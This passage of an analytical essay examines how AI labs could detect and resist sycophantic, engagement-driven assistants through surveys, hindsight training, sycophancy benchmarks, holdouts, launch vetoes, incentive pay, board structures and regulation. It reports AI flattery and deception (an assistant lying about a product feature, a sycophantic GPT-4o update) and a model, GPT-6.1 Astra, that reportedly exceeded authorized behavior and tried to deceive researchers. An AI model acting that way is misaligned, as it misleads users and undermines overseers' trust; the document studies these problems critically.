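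General questions about users' lives are much less likely to detect a change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform told them that "a narrow scope works", because it could reduce unwanted messages to teenagers but would find it very hard to make people happier overall. Similarly, an AI lab should probably ask about specific things, such as whether a piece of advice worked.

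### Asking whether the advice worked

A week after someone asks for advice about a spreadsheet, a landlord or a quarrel, an assistant could ask whether they followed it and what happened. A lab could randomly assign people to two models and compare the two groups' answers, which no individual user can do.

Suppose 60% of people would say the advice had worked. To detect a difference of one percentage point between two models, the lab would need about 38,000 answers for each. If one person in ten answers, it would have to ask about 380,000 people per model.

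The bigger problem is that the users who answer a follow-up survey may not be representative. Suppose candid advice works for 60% of users and flattering advice for 50%. People are more likely to answer if the advice worked, and those who feel let down by the flattering model often stop using it, so the survey can miss them and overstate how well that model's advice worked.

| | Candid model | Flattering model |
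|---|---|---|
| Advice really worked | 60% | 50% |
| Response rate if it worked | 30% | 30% |
| Response rate if it didn't | 10% | 5% |
| Answers saying it worked | 82% | 86% |

The flattering model looks better, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct the error. The lab would have to choose a random sample of users, including people who have left, contact them outside the app, and pay them enough that nearly all of them reply.

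Good response rates are possible over a few weeks but much harder to get over a year. In the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, about 95% of people replied to the follow-up after two to three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and only 439 completed a second survey about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and a lab that surveyed only active users would have missed them.

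Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) add in *Long-term Measurements* that people in trials may behave differently because they know researchers are recording their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues consider it a weak approximation to have a model estimate people's loneliness or stress from their messages instead of surveying them.

Results can also change when researchers reanalyze their data. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the updated report on the four-week ChatGPT trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The small advantages of voice over text in the earlier version were therefore probably not real. The paper recommends deciding beforehand what would count as harm, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result or pick out a good one.

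### Training on hindsight

Asking people later how things turned out could improve training as well as launch decisions, but real outcomes take time to appear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them instead.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. A suitable purchase at the lowest price scores 1, an unsuitable one scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely claims that one model has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the shopper buys it expecting a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but gets −1. The shopper would therefore rate the lie above the truth if asked immediately, but below it if asked after delivery.

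Liang and colleagues had a language model play a shopper who talked to an assistant, chose a product, and gave feedback only after seeing a simulated outcome. They trained one assistant on this delayed feedback and another on immediate feedback, then tested both with 200 real people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
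| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have missed a very large difference in results.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but its errors must not depend on what the assistant tells the shopper. If the simulator treated the false claim about 8K as true, the assistant would again be rewarded for lying.

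This is much easier for televisions, where the researchers had a list of each product's features, than for personal or business advice. Nobody has a list of hidden facts about whether a new cafe will succeed, and a simulator trained on the same text as the assistant might be too optimistic in the same way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for complicated situations that unfold over a long time. They also used small models and made-up shopping tasks. A lab could check a simulator's predictions about real advice against what users report weeks later, which would take far fewer reports than training on them directly.

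### Testing for sycophancy before launch

Sycophancy tests are the cheapest method, because a lab can run them in hours without exposing any users to the new model. They cover several kinds of behavior:

| Type of test | What the simulated user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | States a view, then asks for the model's | Giving a matching view |
| Pressure | Challenges a correct answer, sometimes repeatedly | Abandoning it without a good reason |
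| Feedback | Says they wrote or like a piece of work | Judging the same work more kindly |
| Social | Describes a personal problem or conflict | Validating them or accepting a doubtful premise |

Models differ a lot on such tests. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the view implied by the user's question. Among the leading models it tested, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When users gave instructions instead of chatting, every model became much more likely to go along with claims it would otherwise challenge. A lab that tests only one style of prompt could therefore miss the problem.

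A user may be right, so agreement isn't always sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a benchmark that accounts for this by labeling whether each user claim is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is.

The tests may also measure something different from what users consider sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the concern that the AI models that usually score these tests haven't been checked against human judgment. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people did notice sycophancy increasing across replies that researchers had designed to be progressively more flattering. But people can recognize sycophancy without disliking it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people tended to view excitement positively but not obsequiousness, so a single score could combine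 something they enjoy with something they don't.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether test scores predict effects on users. Naveed and Fain used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and tested each one both on benchmarks and with people. The table leaves out a mildly sycophantic version.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
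|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Which version people used didn't significantly affect how often they changed their minds or how good their final emails were, even though the versions scored very differently on the benchmarks.

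These studies don't show that sycophancy is harmless. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers would probably have missed any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Small samples also let harmful changes past a guardrail. The tasks were also fairly safe. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, sycophantic replies did make people less willing to apologize.

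The ratings were clearer. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. So a lab might not raise its ratings by making its assistant more sycophantic than the ordinary version, but it could expect them to fall if it made the assistant more candid.

To find out which tests are worth using, labs would need to run perhaps ten model versions through both the tests and large randomized trials, and see whether the versions with the worst scores also do users the most harm. Until someone does this, labs have good reason to investigate a version that scores badly, but they can treat a good score only as weak evidence of safety.

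### A schedule for a new default model

This proposed schedule uses a hypothetical lab with 100 million monthly users, 80% of whom are still active a month later. The lab wants to replace its default model, so it gives the new one to 3 million randomly chosen people and keeps another 3 million on the old one. People in both groups stay on their assigned model for six months, even if the lab launches a newer one, unless they ask to switch. The lab still counts those who switch in their original group, because they may be the least satisfied.

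| When | What the lab measures | What it decides | What companies or researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Sycophancy on facts, feedback and personal conflicts, compared with the old model | Whether the new model is safe enough to try on users | Many such tests exist, but nobody has established which scores predict harm |
| One day | Faults, complaints and ratings, and whether answers about code or facts held up | Whether to stop the test. Good ratings alone can't justify a launch | OpenAI has used ratings in A/B tests |
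| One month | Retention, with a margin of 0.1 points, and whether advice from the first week worked | Whether to make the model the default | Spotify uses margins, and researchers have followed up on advice after two to three weeks |
| Six months | Who is still active, who has canceled and how earlier advice turned out, including for people who have left | How much weight the next model's training should give to ratings | Facebook has run half-year holdouts, but no AI lab appears to have published one |

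With 3 million people in each group, a model that has no effect on retention would pass the one-month margin about 86% of the time. For the survey, the lab could invite 400,000 people from each group and would get about 40,000 answers per group if a tenth reply. It would also pay 2,000 randomly chosen people per group to answer. That sample could detect only gaps of about four points or more, but the lab could use it to check whether the larger survey was misleading. If half the original users are still active after six months, the lab could detect a difference of about 0.11 points in that share.

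The schedule delays a launch by at least a month and leaves up to 6% of users on outdated models, which is a disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months. A smaller lab would have to accept a wider margin or rely more on surveys and behavior tests.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update would probably have done well on first-day ratings and might have passed the retention check too, since employees said users liked it and came back more often. The sycophancy tests would have had the best chance of stopping it before anyone used it. If those tests had not stopped it, OpenAI would have had to rely on asking users a few weeks later whether the model's praise had helped them.

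## Who can stop a launch, how staff are paid, and outside checks

Better measurement might not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI launched it even though some of its expert testers had sensed a problem. A lab could follow a careful testing schedule and still repeat this mistake if the people who notice a problem can't stop a launch, or if the people who can stop it earn more by allowing it.

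### Who can say no

OpenAI changed its launch process after withdrawing the update. Until then, it had tested for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) more to track progress than to stop a release. Its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It said it would block launches based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, for some models, an alpha phase in which volunteers try the model first and give direct feedback.

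This should help when a measured gain would otherwise outweigh a concern that no metric captures. Whether it is worth the delays depends on how good the testers are. Suppose 5% of updates do harm that an A/B test can't detect, and testers object to 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about a quarter of their objections would be right. But if launching a harmful update hurts the company ten times as much as delaying a good one, launching over an objection does 2.4 times the harm of delaying a good update, on average, compared with 0.76 times for waiting. The company should then wait whenever testers object. Since most objections would be wrong, it makes sense to let testers delay a launch while someone looks for the problem, rather than cancel it.

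A company can get around such a rule by, for example, giving testers only two days or calling a release minor. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, but it later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behavior. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive researchers.

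The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can lead OpenAI to delay a launch, but weaker evidence that the company would now block a model like HH, the version behind the April update. Users liked HH, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions worries the businesses that pay for it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The company was also under unusual pressure. NPR reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so the delay was also fairly short.

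It also matters who can veto a launch. For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets up a group of company leaders to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership, which is also responsible for growth, can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

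Facebook's integrity teams, which worked on problems such as misinformation and hate speech, could design and test ranking changes but needed other people's approval to launch them. Two cases from 2020 suggest how this can go wrong. In the first, the teams tested a change that demoted posts users would probably call "bad for the world". The New York Times reported that people saw less of this content but also opened Facebook less often. The company then launched a version that demoted the posts less strongly and didn't reduce visits. In the second, which The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents, the teams had a change that stopped ranking posts higher because people were likely to reshare them. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if it would noticeably reduce "meaningful social interactions".

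Integrity teams had to show that their changes didn't reduce use, but growth teams seem to have faced no equally strict test for misinformation. A company could even this out by giving its quality team a guardrail metric that other teams can override only with a written explanation from a named executive. It could still weaken this arrangement by reorganizing. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team in December 2020, a month after the US election, and moved the staff to other teams.

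### Paying people for later results

A manager who can stop a launch may not do so if her bonus depends on it going ahead. One remedy is to tie part of the bonus to the results of a long holdout.

Suppose the imaginary fitness company pays its team $10,000 for each 1% increase in recorded workouts. The exercise notification raises recorded workouts by 1.5% after two weeks but lowers them by 0.5% after a year. A better heart-rate sensor raises them by 0.2% after two weeks and 1% after a year. If the company pays on the two-week result, the team earns $15,000 for the notification and $2,000 for the sensor. The table shows how much of the bonus must depend on the one-year result for the sensor to earn the team more.

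| Terms of the deferred bonus | Share that must depend on the one-year result |
|---|---|
| The company takes money back if workouts fall | 46% |
| No money back, and people who leave still get paid | 57% |
| People who leave get nothing, and the chance of leaving is 20% | 62% |
| People who leave get nothing, and the chance of leaving is 50% | 72% |

Companies often defer pay to keep staff, so people who leave lose it. This weakens the incentive to consider long-term results for those who expect to leave soon, who need it most. A company that wants them to think a year ahead should pay them for the results of their work even after they leave.

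Since a holdout usually can't isolate one team's work, the company could pay all its teams on the combined result. One team can't change that result much, but even a weak incentive can favor what helps the company. In the example of ten teams sharing a notification channel, each notification causes the firm a net loss of 2. A team that receives a tenth of the combined result loses 0.2 by sending one, whereas it gained 0.7 under the original scheme.

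Some platforms score teams against holdouts over 6 to 12 months. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this changes what the teams build.

The evidence on executives is better. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examined 808 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 that asked US companies to pay executives more for long-term performance. The pay was usually in shares or options that executives couldn't cash in for some time, or in rewards for meeting goals over several years. Companies that approve such proposals differ from those that don't, but a company where one wins 50.1% of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49.9%. Comparing companies where proposals narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed is therefore almost like assigning long-term pay at random.

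On the day of the vote, shares did 1.14% better at companies where a proposal narrowly passed than at those where it narrowly failed. For the median company in the sample, worth about $14 billion, that is roughly $160 million. Return on assets, which averaged about 11%, dipped slightly in the year of the vote, though that could easily be chance. It was 0.9 percentage points higher in the second to fourth years. Companies where a proposal passed also spent more on research and obtained more patents.

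The exact size of the effect is doubtful because few votes were close. Flammer and Bansal got the 1.14% by fitting curves through all 808 votes, a method that Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens have warned can give misleading results. Simple comparisons without those curves give a difference of 1.4% for the 65 votes within five points of the threshold and 0.7% for the 152 within ten points, and the second figure isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The votes also weren't binding, so some boards may have ignored them, although long-term pay rose substantially afterward.

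In the study, companies' scores for how they treated employees and the environment improved, but their scores for customers barely changed. Flammer and Bansal had expected this because they thought managers would attend to customers whatever their time horizon. Longer-term pay may therefore correct executives' neglect of the firm's future, but it can't be expected to stop a firm from harming its users when that is profitable.

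The companies in the study all had activist shareholders, and the proposals covered only senior executives. A product manager's pay might work differently, because she has much less influence over the share price.

In a 2022 model of bankers' pay, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp found that moderate requirements to defer pay can make managers more careful under some conditions, but that very strict ones backfire. Employees value money less if they have to wait for it, so incentives become expensive and employers provide weaker ones.

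Clawbacks, which let a company take back pay it has already awarded, also have limits. In 2015, Lilian Chan and colleagues reported that managers at companies that adopted clawbacks to punish misstated accounts manipulated the accounts less but made more real sacrifices, such as cutting research, to reach their targets. A clawback based on a holdout could similarly push teams toward harm that the holdout doesn't measure.

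Competition for staff may also make waiting periods hard to keep. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI would stop making new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest. The company reportedly wanted them to take risks without fear of losing their shares if they were dismissed early.

### Rules that metrics may not override

Beck's proposal that principles should outrank test results has a close equivalent in AI. Labs publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they can refuse to launch a model that doesn't comply.

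OpenAI already had such a document in April 2025, the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no launch test checked for it, so HH could be sycophantic and still pass. OpenAI acknowledged afterward that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests.

The Model Spec also barred the model from pursuing OpenAI's revenue as a goal of its own. As with OpenAI's ad principles, a company could obey this rule and still launch whichever version brings people back most often. To prevent that, the rule would also have to cover how the company chooses between models.

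Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they do us good, rather than because we feel compelled to. The constitution also discourages flattery and permits reliance on Claude only where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills probably does.

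Whether the user would endorse a conversation is a better measure of their welfare than how often they return, but it is much harder to check. Two employees could read the same conversation and disagree. One recent Claude model's near-zero sycophancy score is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the constitution was responsible, or that people who use Claude become less dependent.

Companies find it harder to evade rules that outsiders can check by counting. US regulations limit ads in children's television programs to 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays, so anyone who times the ads can catch a violation. The maker of an assistant could promise to show no more than one ad in every ten replies, or never to send a notification that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI has promised to put trust ahead of revenue in its ads, but outsiders can't check that by counting.

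Even countable limits have loopholes. A company could comply with a cap on ads, for example, by making each ad more intrusive. It can also rewrite its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, though a public change usually attracts more attention than a small adjustment to a launch criterion.

### Owners and boards

Executives under pressure from investors may weaken the rules, so OpenAI and Anthropic have given some power to people who are supposed to put the company's mission first.

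| Structure | Intended effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (both companies) | Directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects | Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this, and users can't |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake choose some of the directors, and eventually a majority | As Anthropic described it in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent |
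| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | Much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board |

OpenAI accepted a stricter duty when it reorganized in October 2025. Its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. This could matter a great deal for a dangerous model, but it's less clear that a board would treat a slightly too flattering assistant as a safety question.

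In the best-known test of such a structure, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. The old board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. The employees had several reasons to object, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

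The French food company Danone had a similar experience. In 2020, its shareholders voted almost unanimously to write social and environmental goals into its statutes. Less than a year later, after pressure from activist investors over weak results, the board removed the chief executive who had championed the change.

Evidence from Denmark is more encouraging. Foundations control several large companies there, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. In 2018, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Foundation ownership may not be the cause, because founders who set up a foundation may already run unusually stable businesses. These companies also developed over decades, while OpenAI is still trying to raise billions from investors.

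Patient owners could relieve the pressure on executives to produce good numbers every quarter, but a foundation can also tolerate a profitable product that harms its customers. There is no public record of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation stopping a model that users liked.

### Assessors, lawsuits and the law

Boards rely heavily on what executives tell them and would be more useful with independent information. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors don't check whether people are better off after using ChatGPT for six months, but the same arrangement could give outsiders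 access to a holdout.

Outside pressure matters most when a firm profits from harming its users. In October 2023, 33 US states jointly sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively and had misled the public about the dangers. The complaint cites an internal estimate that a 13-year-old user had a lifetime value of about $270. If the states are right, compulsive use served Meta's long-run interest as well as its short-run metrics, so this isn't over-optimization in the sense used here.

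In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and asked for independent audits and safety tests before release. State attorneys general have since sued chatbot makers, including OpenAI.

A lawsuit can make harm expensive, but it usually comes years after the launch, when the people responsible may have left. It can also discourage a company from studying harm, because the research could be used in court. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta ended a research project after people who had stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed.

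A law could remove that choice by requiring the largest platforms and assistants to keep a holdout for 12 months and show the results to an auditor. If the law required them to measure only retention, a company could present users' attachment to a flattering assistant as proof of quality. The company could also choose an especially poor old version for comparison, or give its riskiest features to both groups. The auditor would need to check how the company assigned people to groups, which outcomes it chose in advance and who dropped out. Urgent security fixes would have to go to both groups, because leaving people exposed for a year would be unethical.

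Companies might also run required holdouts late. The US Food and Drug Administration can require drug makers to do more studies after it approves a drug. Researchers who followed about 600 of these studies found that companies hadn't started roughly a fifth of them five or six years later. A requirement for holdouts would need deadlines and penalties.

Existing laws mostly deal with particular features or serious harm. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That ban would be hard to apply to an assistant that slightly reduces millions of people's willingness to apologize, because no single case looks significant. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for large online platforms, which must assess risks to users' well-being and pay for independent audits.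 In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications broke that law.

Since January 2026, California law has required companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction. A company can therefore comply by adding a reminder and still choose models by how often people return.

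In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its *Preparedness Framework*. It has since published a second framework, which explains how its practices meet EU and California rules and covers harmful manipulation. This suggests that regulation can lead a lab to cover a risk it had stopped tracking. However, the EU code behind the second framework covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary flattery about a business plan.

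### Losing users to rivals

A lab that accepts these restrictions alone may lose users to competitors that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this reasoning to the pace of AI development. All the labs might be safer if they all slowed down, but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. By August 2026, the leading labs had signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, and were taking measures such as slowing some releases, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) warned that agreement might be difficult.

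OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says the company may adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but one lab's carelessness could still lead another to lower its standards.

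Refusing to launch a flattering assistant should set a lab back much less than pausing its research would. A lab that stops training falls behind on everything, whereas one that blocks a flattering model may be able to launch a more candid version with the same abilities a few weeks later. In the earlier subscription example, an assistant that felt like a friend raised the expected profit from a subscriber by only about 3%. A lab could survive without that extra profit, though executives who are trying to raise money might be reluctant to give it up.

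OpenAI's experience doesn't settle how many users a lab would lose by making its assistant more candid. ChatGPT kept growing after the company withdrew HH, but many users protested against the less validating GPT-5. A candid assistant would still appeal to many people, judging by the experiment in which nearly half of participants didn't choose the sycophantic version. A lab could lose fewer users by making candor the default and letting people ask for encouragement.

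If candor did turn out to lose labs money, a common standard would protect those that chose it. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Those standards were meant to keep people in control of very capable AI, but labs could take the same approach to sycophancy by all running the same tests and publishing the scores. An agreement between competitors to hold back popular products could break antitrust law, so a regulator might have to set the limits. Publishing scores would be simpler and could help even without limits, because a company buying an assistant for its staff could compare how readily each one tells people what they want to hear.
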